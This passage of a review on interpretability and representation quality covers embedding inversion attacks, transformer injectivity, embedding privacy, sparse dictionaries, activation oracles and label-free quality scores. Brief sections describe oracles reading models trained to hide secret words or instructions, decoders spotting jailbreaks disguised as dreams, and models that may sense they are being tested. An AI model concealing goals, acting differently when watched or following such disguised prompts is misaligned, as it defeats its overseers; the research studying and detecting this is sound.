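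Vec2Text needs millions of training texts and repeated access to the encoder, but more recent methods need less. In ALGEN (2025), as described in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), the attacker trains a decoder for their own encoder on public text, then learns a linear map from the target encoder's space to their own encoder's space. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs no trained decoder. An ordinary language model proposes sentences, and the attacker selects among them using a linear map, which they update as they query the target encoder.

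Newer commercial encoders can also be inverted. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. It recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization. For GTR-base, the figures were 14.8% and 11.1%. All four figures are far below the 92% above, but this version stopped after five rounds and kept only one candidate, and the training and test texts were also different. The health-related instructions may have been easier to recover because many use stock phrases, which are easier to predict.

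### Is there enough room in the vector?

A fixed-length list of numbers can have enough capacity to hold a whole passage. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so 32 tokens take about 500 bits. A vector of 768 16-bit numbers has 12,288 bits, enough for about 787 tokens, or more if the text is ordinary prose, where many tokens are predictable. The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* gives the same example with 32-bit numbers, which double the capacity to 24,576 bits.

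An encoder's output representation therefore has enough room for all the information in a short text. If any is missing, the cause must be the network's architecture or its training.

### Different prompts, different vectors

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability 1, a transformer language model never gives two different prompts the same final hidden state at the last token. The map from prompt to hidden state is therefore injective, so in the strict sense it loses no information about the prompt.

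The theorem covers models that process text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The initial weights must be drawn from a continuous probability distribution, and training must take a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point. ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, fails this condition because it has a kink at zero, but GELU, the smoother function used in GPT-2, satisfies it.

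The proof treats the squared distance between the vectors of two different prompts as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a polynomial in one variable is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors, so the distance isn't zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same vector. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair shares a vector is also zero. Training preserves this property because a gradient step almost never flattens a region of weights with positive volume into one with none.

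They also looked for collisions in trained models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.62, against a collision threshold of 0.000001. For two of the models, they then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary, one at a time. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, about 343 billion per model by their count.

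The proof assumes exact real numbers, which computers don't have. GPT-2 accepts 1,024 tokens, and telling all prompts of that length apart takes about 16,000 bits. If we store its final hidden state as 768 sixteen-bit numbers, we have only 12,288 bits, so some prompts must share a vector. Nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish, though, and collisions between real texts seem to be very rare. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports none in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

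For language models of this kind, the theorem proves what Pimentel and colleagues had to assume, that different texts get different vectors. Like their argument, it applies equally to untrained networks. It guarantees no minimum distance between the vectors, so a trained model can be injective and still come arbitrarily close to giving two texts the same vector, as a perfect predictor sometimes would. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to next-token probabilities, which would mean that they also identify the prompt.

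### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also provide an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the exact prompt from the model's weights and the vectors at every position in one chosen layer. The output representation at the last token alone is not enough for SIPIT to work.

In a left-to-right model, the vector at the first position depends only on the first token. SIPIT tries tokens at that position until one reproduces the vector. It then keeps that token and does the same for the second position, and so on. This takes at most about a million trials for a 20-token prompt with GPT-2's vocabulary, even though there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of this length, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

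Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, applied a similar search to GPT-2's last layer, again using the vectors at all positions. The most thorough version recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly, and most errors in the study involved common function words. The results of such a search can be checked by running the recovered tokens back through the model, since a wrong token produces a visible mismatch with the target vectors.

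Each vector in these experiments had to identify only one new token. Recovering the whole prompt from the last vector is much harder, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for it to future work. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tried it with trained decoders on varied web text. The percentages of tokens they recovered from the final hidden state at the last position were:

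| Text length in tokens | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.8 | 35.7 |
| 64 | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| 256 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 512 | 5.3 | 5.6 |

The decoder recovered very little of long texts. For a smaller transformer that Badger trained on next-token prediction, it recovered 5.0% of 512 tokens, compared with 4.7% for an untrained one.

When Badger trained an encoder and a decoder together to reproduce the text, a transformer preserved 95.4% of 256 tokens in a vector of only 512 numbers, so the size of the vector isn't the obstacle. To check whether the decoders were too weak, Badger also froze such encoders and trained new decoders for them. With 512 tokens, a transformer's recovery fell from 43.3% to 33.5%, so the new decoders missed some information, but not nearly enough to explain a result of 5%. However, the new decoders had an easier task because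 these encoders had already learned to produce vectors that a decoder could read. Vec2Text also did much better on short texts, helped by repeated corrections and encoders built for embedding.

The theorem implies that the last vector identifies the whole prompt, but a decoder given a reasonable amount of training recovers little of a long prompt. The vector therefore has complete mutual information with the prompt but little usable information about it, in the sense defined in the last section.

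Successful inversion shows only that information is present in the vector, and that information may have very little effect on the vector. In the glass-artist example, the guess after two rounds still had the wrong birthday and town, but its embedding already had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the target embedding. A search engine that compares angles would hardly distinguish the two texts, even though the birthday could be recovered from the target embedding.

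### Privacy

Many companies store embeddings of their documents in vector databases, sometimes with an outside provider that never receives the text. Other systems run a model's first layers on the user's device and send only the hidden representations to a server. Inversion can recover text from such representations, so withholding the text itself may not keep it private.

Adding noise to the vectors can weaken a simple attack. Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate of GTR's embeddings. Search quality fell by about 2%, while the overlap between reconstructed and original text fell to 13% of its earlier value. However, they had trained their decoder on clean embeddings. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) instead trains a network to remove the noise, then trains the decoder on the cleaned vectors.

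Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 forms of normally distributed noise added to hidden representations, usually from halfway through a language model. An attacker had to pick the right prompt from a list of candidates. No form gave even moderate privacy while keeping the model moderately useful. One form cut a simple attacker's success on Mistral-7B to 7%, compared with 93% to 95% for other noise that damaged the predictions equally. But an attacker who knew which directions contained the noise and gave them less weight succeeded every time. The same trade-off should arise at the final hidden state, where every direction affects the scores.

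In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument concerns training data, not the vectors a model computes from a user's prompt, and they want those vectors to have the same legal protection as the prompt. Their case is strongest for systems that store vectors for every position, because anyone with the model's weights can recover the exact text from them. The methods above are unlikely to recover all of a long document from a single embedding, but nobody has shown that names or diagnoses in it are safe from recovery. Elaasar and Lopes recommend that organisations assess the risk of inversion and control access to the embeddings they store.

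## Can a representation be described without choosing the concepts first?

Probes can miss whatever a network has learned outside the researcher's list of concepts, as Feldhus and Kopf point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). If nobody has labelled photographs for motion blur, no probe will show that an encoder represents it. Inversion needs no such list, but it returns another text or image, which someone must still interpret. Other methods start from the representation and look for the concepts afterwards.

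### Predicting the cluster from the labels

Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, reversed the usual probe by predicting the representation from labels instead of labels from the representation. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 clusters by the distances between their encoder vectors. Then they trained a linear predictor to guess each photograph's cluster from a long list of labels describing it. If the labels predict the cluster well, the encoder groups images in a way that people have words for.

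The quantity they estimate is the mutual information between the cluster C and the labels Y:

I(C; Y) = H(C) − H(C | Y)

As with an ordinary probe, the predictor's loss gives a lower bound. The estimate grows with the number of clusters, so comparing encoders requires using the same number for each.

Reversing the probe changes the result when an encoder represents combinations. In the toy network's early layer, each of the four pictures has its own vector and so would form its own cluster. A linear predictor can predict the cluster from the colour and species labels, so the reversed probe recovers the full 2 bits, whereas a linear probe for species recovers 0.

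Laina and colleagues used ImageNet's own class labels and added the outputs of classifiers for other objects, scenes, materials, textures and photographic style. Some of their results, with the information rescaled so that 100 is the maximum, were:

| Encoder | Architecture | Linear probe accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Information shared with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCL-v2, no labels | ResNet-50 | 67.6 | 68.9 |
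| DINO, no labels | ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| MoCo-v3, no labels | ResNet-50 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| Trained on labels | ResNet-50 | – | 83.2 |
| DINO, no labels | Vision transformer | 78.2 | 81.5 |
| Trained on labels | Vision transformer | – | 94.4 |

The two measures correlate strongly across encoders but can disagree. DINO scores almost eight points higher than PCL-v2 on a linear probe, while the labels predict both encoders' clusters equally well. The encoders trained on labels score far higher than the others, partly because the list included the classes they had learned.

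Newer encoders trained without labels also seem to group images more by ImageNet's classes. For MoCo-v1, an early one, the class labels alone gave a score of 47.7, and adding labels for scenes or materials raised it by almost 3 points. For MoCo-v3, the class labels gave 67.7, and the same additions raised it by at most 0.3 points.

This method still needs a vocabulary, but it can reveal where the vocabulary lacks a needed label. One encoder had two clusters that both matched the label "French horn", and the predictor kept confusing them until Laina and colleagues added labels such as "person". A larger limitation is that clusters reflect only what dominates the distances between vectors. The birthday that Vec2Text recovered from an embedding barely affected that embedding's cosine similarity to others, so a reversed probe would probably miss it.

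### Sparse dictionaries

The sparse autoencoders discussed earlier need no labels at all. The directions they learn form a sparse dictionary, and each vector a is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

Here d₁ to d_c are the directions, at most k of the weights z are positive, and the rest are zero. Training chooses the directions and weights together to minimise the squared error over many vectors.

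The method assumes that the representation of a combination is the sum of the representations of its parts. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that an image encoder's vector for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball was close to the sum of its vectors for an elephant and for a pink ball. Only about ten such combinations were tested. The paper also cites a 2015 study of word embeddings by Faruqui and co-workers, in which people picked the word that did not belong in a group. They succeeded 57% of the time with groups based on the original coordinates and 71% with groups based on sparse ones.

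Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, fitted a dictionary of 32,000 directions to DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels. DINOv2 turns an image into 261 vectors of 768 numbers each: one for each of 256 patches, a summary vector, and four "registers" that belong to no patch. Using about eight directions per vector, the dictionary reproduced more than 88% of the vectors' variance.

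Fel and colleagues trained a linear readout on DINOv2's vectors for each task to find out which directions matter for it. They calculated each direction's importance by multiplying its average weight z by the score the readout gives it. Classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth relied on largely different directions.

For many ImageNet classes, one of the three most important directions was active everywhere except on the object. The one for rabbits, for example, was active on the grass around a rabbit, but not when the researchers masked the rabbit. They call these "Elsewhere" concepts. A heat map of such a direction would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the background. These concepts are the best argument for the method, since it is hard to imagine anyone labelling a dataset for the area outside a rabbit only in images that contain one.

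The top 50 directions for outlining objects all followed contours. To study the directions for depth, Fel and colleagues altered the images, for instance by blurring away shadows. They found groups of directions that responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture. Hundreds of directions were active only on the registers, and those they inspected tracked properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur.

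People still chose all of these names after looking at examples, so a name can be wrong or too broad, as with the "living room" feature that ignored French. The dictionary also did not quite fit the theory behind it, which expects nearly perpendicular directions that are rarely active. Many directions were similar to one another, and some pairs, such as those for white shirts and black shirts, pointed opposite ways. Three were active across the whole dataset and indicated a patch's position. Fel and colleagues suggest that a vector may instead be a sum of several mixtures, for example one that places it among animals and another among colours. A concept would then be a region of the space rather than a direction.

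Two dictionaries trained on the same vectors can also differ greatly. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. The features from a single run are one possible description among many, so a concept missing from them is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

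Fel and colleagues made the results much more reproducible by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real DINOv2 vectors. But the constraint does this by ruling out alternatives, so agreement between runs does not show that the network uses these directions.

### Training a language model to describe activations

A more direct approach is to give a vector to a language model and ask what the vector means. The model that produced the vector is called the target, and the model that describes it is called the verbaliser, which is often a copy of the target. Patchscopes, an early method, uses a verbaliser with no extra training for this task and inserts the vector in place of a word's own representation.

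Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced a trained version, LatentQA, in 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model first writes a prompt that gives the target some attribute, such as a persona, along with questions and answers about that attribute. The researchers record the target's activations as it reads the prompt, then train the verbaliser to answer the questions from those activations.

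In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested LatentQA and Patchscopes on facts about things named in the target's input, such as a country's currency. They read layers 1 to 15 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and counted an answer as right if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. LatentQA averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a wider range of tasks, about a million examples in all. They kept the LatentQA questions and added yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets. In a third task, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. This last task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. The oracle receives each vector v at a placeholder token, whose own representation h changes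 to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, whichever layer it came from. Karvonen and colleagues trained on layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target and tested on the middle one.

The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the scores were closer, at 59% and 52%. The oracle was often wrong, and it had not been trained to express doubt.

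An oracle's answer doesn't show what in the vector led to it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting a sparse dictionary between the target and the verbaliser. An encoder reads layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 directions at each token, and passes only those to the verbaliser. The researchers first train the encoder and verbaliser together on web text, where the verbaliser must predict the next 16 tokens from the activations of the previous 16. They then freeze the encoder and train the verbaliser to answer questions about how the target represents its user.

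In the essay *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), Steinhardt argues that such a bottleneck keeps the answers grounded in the representation, because people can inspect the short list of directions behind each answer. But the bottleneck can also remove information. Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder could detect that a disguised prompt was about to make Llama give dangerous instructions. When the request was framed as a dream, the decoder succeeded 50% of the time, and every other method succeeded less than 30% of the time. On another type of disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's score. The directions also stopped becoming easier for people to interpret after about 100 million tokens of training.

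In one of the paper's examples, Llama refused 50 harmful requests and usually cited the user's safety, but in about half the cases the decoder's output described Llama as concerned about legal liability. Inspection showed that a direction associated with legal matters was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases, so the decoder's answer probably came from the activations. This finding is much weaker evidence about why Llama refused, because any request for help with a crime might activate that direction.

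### Is retrieval enough?

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether these methods need training. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with its surrounding text. An ordinary language model then describes a new vector without access to the text that produced it. The model looks up the nearest stored vectors, reads their texts and guesses a common theme. It averages the matching vectors to get a direction for the theme, removes that direction from the new vector and searches again for the next theme.

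They compared this agent with an activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder, reading Gemma-2-9B at around layer 32 of 42:

| Task | Retrieval agent | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a given concept (AUC) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| The same, against closely related texts only (AUC) | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Finding the secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Finding the user's gender as the model assumes it | 94% | 91% | 72% |

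The scores for the secret word also count related words, such as "fire" for "flame", so they are not comparable with the 21% above. The secret-word task is the only one in the table that does not specify what kind of concept to look for, and the oracle did best on it. But when the task was to list the main themes of a passage from its average vector, the agent covered more of them than either trained method. The agent did poorly at first on summaries of American legislation, because the database contained few legal texts, but improved after the researchers added some.

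Balasubramanian and Feizi compare trained methods to a lossy database, a compressed copy of the examples they learned from. Their results show that most of these tasks require little more than finding similar examples. A harder test might still reveal differences between the methods.

### Does the description come from the activation?

A verbaliser is a language model that has learned facts from its own training. If it can recover the word "Japan" from the target's activations, it can name the yen without further information from the target. A correct answer therefore would not show whether the target had learned Japan's currency. Li and colleagues designed several controls for this.

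They first gave an ordinary copy of Llama the input text and the question, with no activations. It averaged 64%, the same as LatentQA. For another model, Ministral-8B, the text alone did better, at 68% against 61%. Next, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the input from the activations at layer 15 and gave Llama only the reconstruction. Llama again averaged 64% across the six types of question. So scores on these questions, which earlier papers used to show that verbalisers work, don't show whether a verbaliser is reading the target's knowledge or its input.

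Li and colleagues wanted questions whose answers could not be inferred from the input text, so they trained the target model on biographies of invented people and then gave it questions containing those people's names. When the names were clues to the facts, LatentQA got the country right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. With made-up names and made-up facts, LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on every question, although the target model had learned the answers.

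They then taught made-up facts to the verbaliser as well, and LatentQA averaged 24%. But when only the verbaliser had been taught the facts, LatentQA averaged 27%. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing accounts for part of both scores. Still, if the verbaliser's answers faithfully reflected what the target had learned, the score should have been much higher when the target had been taught the facts too.

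The verbaliser may not be the only cause of the failure. A linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 25% on facts both models had learned, so the activations may not have held those facts in a usable form. A model can learn someone's favourite food without retrieving it each time the person's name appears.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with their own set of shuffled facts, giving the target only a sentence with the person's name. Their oracles for open models got about 14% right, compared with 5% for an untrained verbaliser, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The secret-word results are further evidence, because the words do not appear in the prompt and the oracle never trained on models with secrets. Oracles can therefore report some information that is in neither the target's input nor their own training data, though not reliably. In both tests, researchers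 had deliberately trained the information into the target.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) generated training questions about a model's ordinary reasoning. They had another language model split a written chain of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. Training on these questions instead of LatentQA's raised the oracle's score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.44. Oracles did best on activations from 62% of the way through Qwen3-8B. None of the verbalisers described here read the final hidden state.

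Even the improved oracles often invented details, though asking the same question several times helped. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 47% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94% were right, but only a fifth of the cases remained. Oracles trained for particular tasks never outperformed simple linear probes on those tasks.

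Natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026 by researchers mostly at Anthropic, get their training signal from the activation itself. One model describes an activation vector in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The first model gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained a pair on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and tested it on essays by English learners, among other texts. Qwen was usually better at naming attributes such as the writer's native language from descriptions of a few activations than from the text itself, under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. This reverses the result of Li and colleagues' first control. A classifier trained on the essays might also find this information, so the result does not prove that the text lacked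 it.

Some checks can show whether a description depends on the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which uses a different method, swaps one activation for another and tests whether the description changes accordingly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) adds and subtracts activations to form analogies, and the descriptions mostly name the word that completes the analogy.

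A description can pass such checks and still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses descriptions of a model as believing it is being tested. The activation might instead encode that the prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. If the first model always writes "suspects a test" for such activations, the second model can learn which vector goes with that phrase and rebuild the vector accurately, whether or not the target model suspects anything.

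## How is the quality of a representation measured without a fixed task?

People who publish an encoder rarely know what others will use it for. One user may sort medical notes with it and another may search a film archive. The publishers therefore want to know how good its vectors are in general, as well as what particular information the vectors contain.

### Averages over many tasks

Researchers usually test the representation on many tasks. They freeze the encoder, train a linear probe for each classification task and average the scores. Retrieval tasks need no probe, only a check of whether the right documents have the embeddings closest to the query's. For text, the standard collection of tasks is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which also includes clustering and judging how similar two sentences are.

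The average depends on which tasks are in the collection. Suppose an encoder for the four toy pictures keeps only the species. It gets all of the species questions and half of the colour questions right. Its average is 95% on a benchmark with nine species tasks and one colour task, but 55% on a benchmark with one species task and nine colour tasks.

Encoders with similar average scores can differ widely on individual datasets. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou et al., 2026) tested image encoders on 18 datasets. DINOv3 averaged 79.8% and AIMv2, an encoder of the same size, averaged 79.4%. But DINOv3 was 12 points better on images with speckle noise, and AIMv2 was 6.5 points better on infographics.

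How models rank also depends on the type of test. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) cites earlier work in which linear probes, nearest-neighbour classifiers and further training of the whole network ranked models inconsistently. Testing on many tasks also takes a lot of computation and requires labels. Researchers have therefore looked for scores they can compute from the vectors alone.

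### Effective rank

When an encoder learns without labels, its vectors can collapse, so that they vary along only a few directions. Effective rank measures how many directions the vectors really use. Put the vectors for many inputs into a table, one per row, and divide each singular value of the table by the sum of them all. This gives shares p_i that add up to 1, and

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

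Four equal singular values have shares of 1/4 each, so their entropy is ln 4 and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17 and the effective rank is about 1.2. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases because it is the number of singular values above zero.

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues proposed effective rank as a measure of quality in *RankMe* (2022). A linear probe multiplies the representation by its weights and adds a constant, which together can raise the rank by at most one. A low-rank representation therefore limits how well a probe can fit labels with many classes. Garrido and colleagues trained 110 image encoders with five label-free methods and evaluated them on 11 datasets. Choosing the training settings by effective rank instead of by accuracy on labelled ImageNet images lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point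 on average.

A high rank was necessary for good performance but not sufficient. For instance, one method's best encoder on a dataset of car models did not have the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues recommend using the score only to compare runs of the same training method.

Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *LiDAR* that a simple linear map can change the singular values arbitrarily. Stretching the three weak directions in the example above raises the effective rank from 1.2 to 4, but a linear probe can undo the stretching with its weights and extract the same information. Even a random network can have a high effective rank.

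Their alternative uses several altered copies of each image. Let Σ_b be the covariance of the images' average vectors, and let Σ_w be the covariance of the copies around the average for their own image. LiDAR is the effective rank computed from the eigenvalues of

Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2)

A direction therefore adds little to the score if copies of one image differ along it as much as different images do. Stretching the representation along a direction changes both covariances equally, so it has almost no effect on the score.

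Thilak and colleagues tested RankMe and LiDAR on I-JEPA, which trains a network to predict the representations of hidden parts of an image. They used Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of networks that the score and the linear probe rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. LiDAR's advantage depended heavily on which networks they compared. When they varied one training setting at a time, the correlation was 0.58 for RankMe and 0.82 for LiDAR. When they varied all the settings at random, it was 0.83 for RankMe and 0.84 for LiDAR, and RankMe computed on altered images reached 0.90.

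Arputharaj and colleagues compared RankMe with other label-free scores on 260 vision models and six datasets, and found that it was not the most reliable predictor of accuracy. They had expected it to detect collapse but not to capture quality fully, because effective rank also counts directions that do not help tell classes apart. This does not contradict the original result, because these models differed in architecture and training method. Garrido and colleagues had also computed the rank on the output of a projector, an extra network used only during training. Public models usually come without it, so Arputharaj and colleagues had to use the encoder's output.

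The most reliable score in that study was intrinsic dimension, which is estimated from the distances between each vector and its two nearest neighbours. If the vectors fill d dimensions evenly, a fraction 2^(−d) of them have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. This fraction is one half on a line and about 0.1% in ten dimensions. As with the other scores, the reliability of intrinsic dimension depended on the architecture and the training objective.

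Some scores mainly predict the results of a particular test. Arputharaj and colleagues found that the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, correlated with the accuracy of linear probes but not with that of a nearest-neighbour classifier. They therefore attribute the correlation to how they fitted the probes.

### Scoring the context instead of the encoder

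*Contextures* instead scores the context variable, which is the label, copy or caption that training pairs with each input. The paper argues that the link between input and context should be neither too weak nor too strong. If captions are unrelated to their images, every singular value is 0 and there is nothing to learn. If the context is an exact copy of the input, every singular value is 1, so training does not favour any function of the input over another. An encoder then needs many coordinates, some for functions that vary too abruptly to learn easily, and a probe on that many coordinates needs more labelled examples.

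The score for an encoder with d coordinates is

τ_d = 1/(1 − s_{d+1}²) + β (s_1² + … + s_d²)/(s_1² + … + s_{d₀}²)

where s_i are the singular values, d₀ is the largest number of coordinates considered, and β is a constant, set to 1 in the experiments. The first term is large if the encoder leaves out a function that the context reveals well. The second grows with the number of coordinates and stands for the cost of fitting a probe to them. The context's score τ is the smallest τ_d, and lower is better.

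For the toy pictures and their captions, the singular values were 0.9 for species, 0.4 for colour and 0.36 for the combination. With d₀ = 3, τ_d is 1.93 for one coordinate, 2.03 for two and 2.00 for three. The score is the lowest of these, 1.93, so the best encoder by this measure keeps only species. With perfect captions, all three singular values would be 1. Leaving out any function would make the first term infinite, so the best encoder would keep all three, for a score of 2.

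The formula can give a misleading score when the link is weak. If the species word and the colour word were each right only 55% of the time, the singular values would be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01. The score would be 1.51, better than the score for the far more informative captions above, because the second term depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values. The derivation rules out this case by assuming that the largest singular value is close to 1.

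Zhai and colleagues tested the score on 28 datasets with 140 contexts each, using the exact singular functions as the encoder so that training errors could not affect the result. Most contexts paired each data point with similar ones, under varying definitions of "similar". The correlation between the score and the actual prediction error had a median of 0.59 and a mean of 0.43. It was above 0.5 on 16 datasets and negative on four.

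One cause of failure is that the score uses only the singular values, so it cannot distinguish two contexts that have similar values but reveal different information. The best context also depends on the task. On the abalone data, the answer depended mostly on the first five singular functions, and the weakest of three contexts gave the lowest error. In the task of deciding whether a handwritten digit was greater than 4, the useful information was spread over more than a hundred functions, and the strongest context performed best. According to the paper, it is possible to construct a task on which any given score that ignores the task fails.

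### Middle layers and last layers

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, on 32 English tasks from MTEB. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle.

The gains are smaller in newer models. Odonnat and colleagues trained linear probes on nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families for 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. They compared the output of the last layer with the output of a layer 60% of the way through. They also tried a rescaled vector from inside that layer, just before its feed-forward network. Average accuracies for four of the models, in per cent, were:

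| Model | Last layer | Layer at 60% depth | Rescaled vector at 60% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

Moving to the earlier layer changed accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 points across the nine models, while using the rescaled vector raised it by 2.0 to 3.5 points. Rescaling cannot add information, so much of this gain probably comes from a format that the probe can use more easily. The researchers chose the 60% depth after seeing the test results, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new tasks.

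Studies disagree about which layer is best. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that performance on most types of MTEB task dipped at 40% to 60% depth and peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. *ReverseEOL* (2026) reports that the second-to-last layer gave the best or nearly the best results on sentence similarity in most of its tests.

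This dip also casts doubt on one explanation for why middle layers do well. Skean and colleagues measured how widely the vectors of a prompt's tokens spread over different directions, using an entropy closely related to effective rank. This entropy fell in the middle layers of models that predict the next token, and Skean and colleagues argue that this compression removes noise while keeping what matters. Rizwan and colleagues saw the same fall in entropy, but the embeddings from those layers were weak and improved only as the entropy rose again.

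A simpler explanation is that the final hidden state at each position is used only to predict the next token. Suppose an enthusiastic film review and a hostile one both break off after "We saw it in New". The next word is almost certainly "York" in both, so a perfect predictor would have nearly the same final hidden state for each. The reviewer's opinion matters for later words, but the model can retrieve it from earlier layers when it predicts those words. A probe for opinion should therefore work better on those layers. Many tests average the final hidden states over all positions, but this helps only partly, because each state is still used only to predict its own next token.

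If this is right, the last layer should do best when training acts on its vector directly and the new task resembles the training task. Several results fit:

- In *Layer by Layer*, the image classifier ViT and the label-free encoder DINOv2 improved all the way to the last layer, while AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, peaked in the middle.
- *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) tested models trained to produce embeddings for document search. One did best at its last layer by more than 2.5 points, and for another the choice of layer made almost no difference.
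- *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) cites studies of networks trained to colour images, in which the middle layers were better for classification.
- Odonnat and colleagues found that an image model's middle layers were best on data very different from its training data. After further training on the new data, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer.

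BEiT is an exception in *Layer by Layer*, because its last layer was still its best for classification even though it learns by predicting hidden image patches from that layer.

A poor score at the last layer is therefore weak evidence that a network failed to extract some information. Last-layer scores can also distort comparisons between networks. *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) found that the last layer was rarely the most useful, and that the best layer differed between models. Ranking those models by their last layers partly measures how close each model's last layer is to its best. The last layer is still the right one to measure for the narrower question of what information can affect the network's immediate answer.

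### Do better representations have clearer features?

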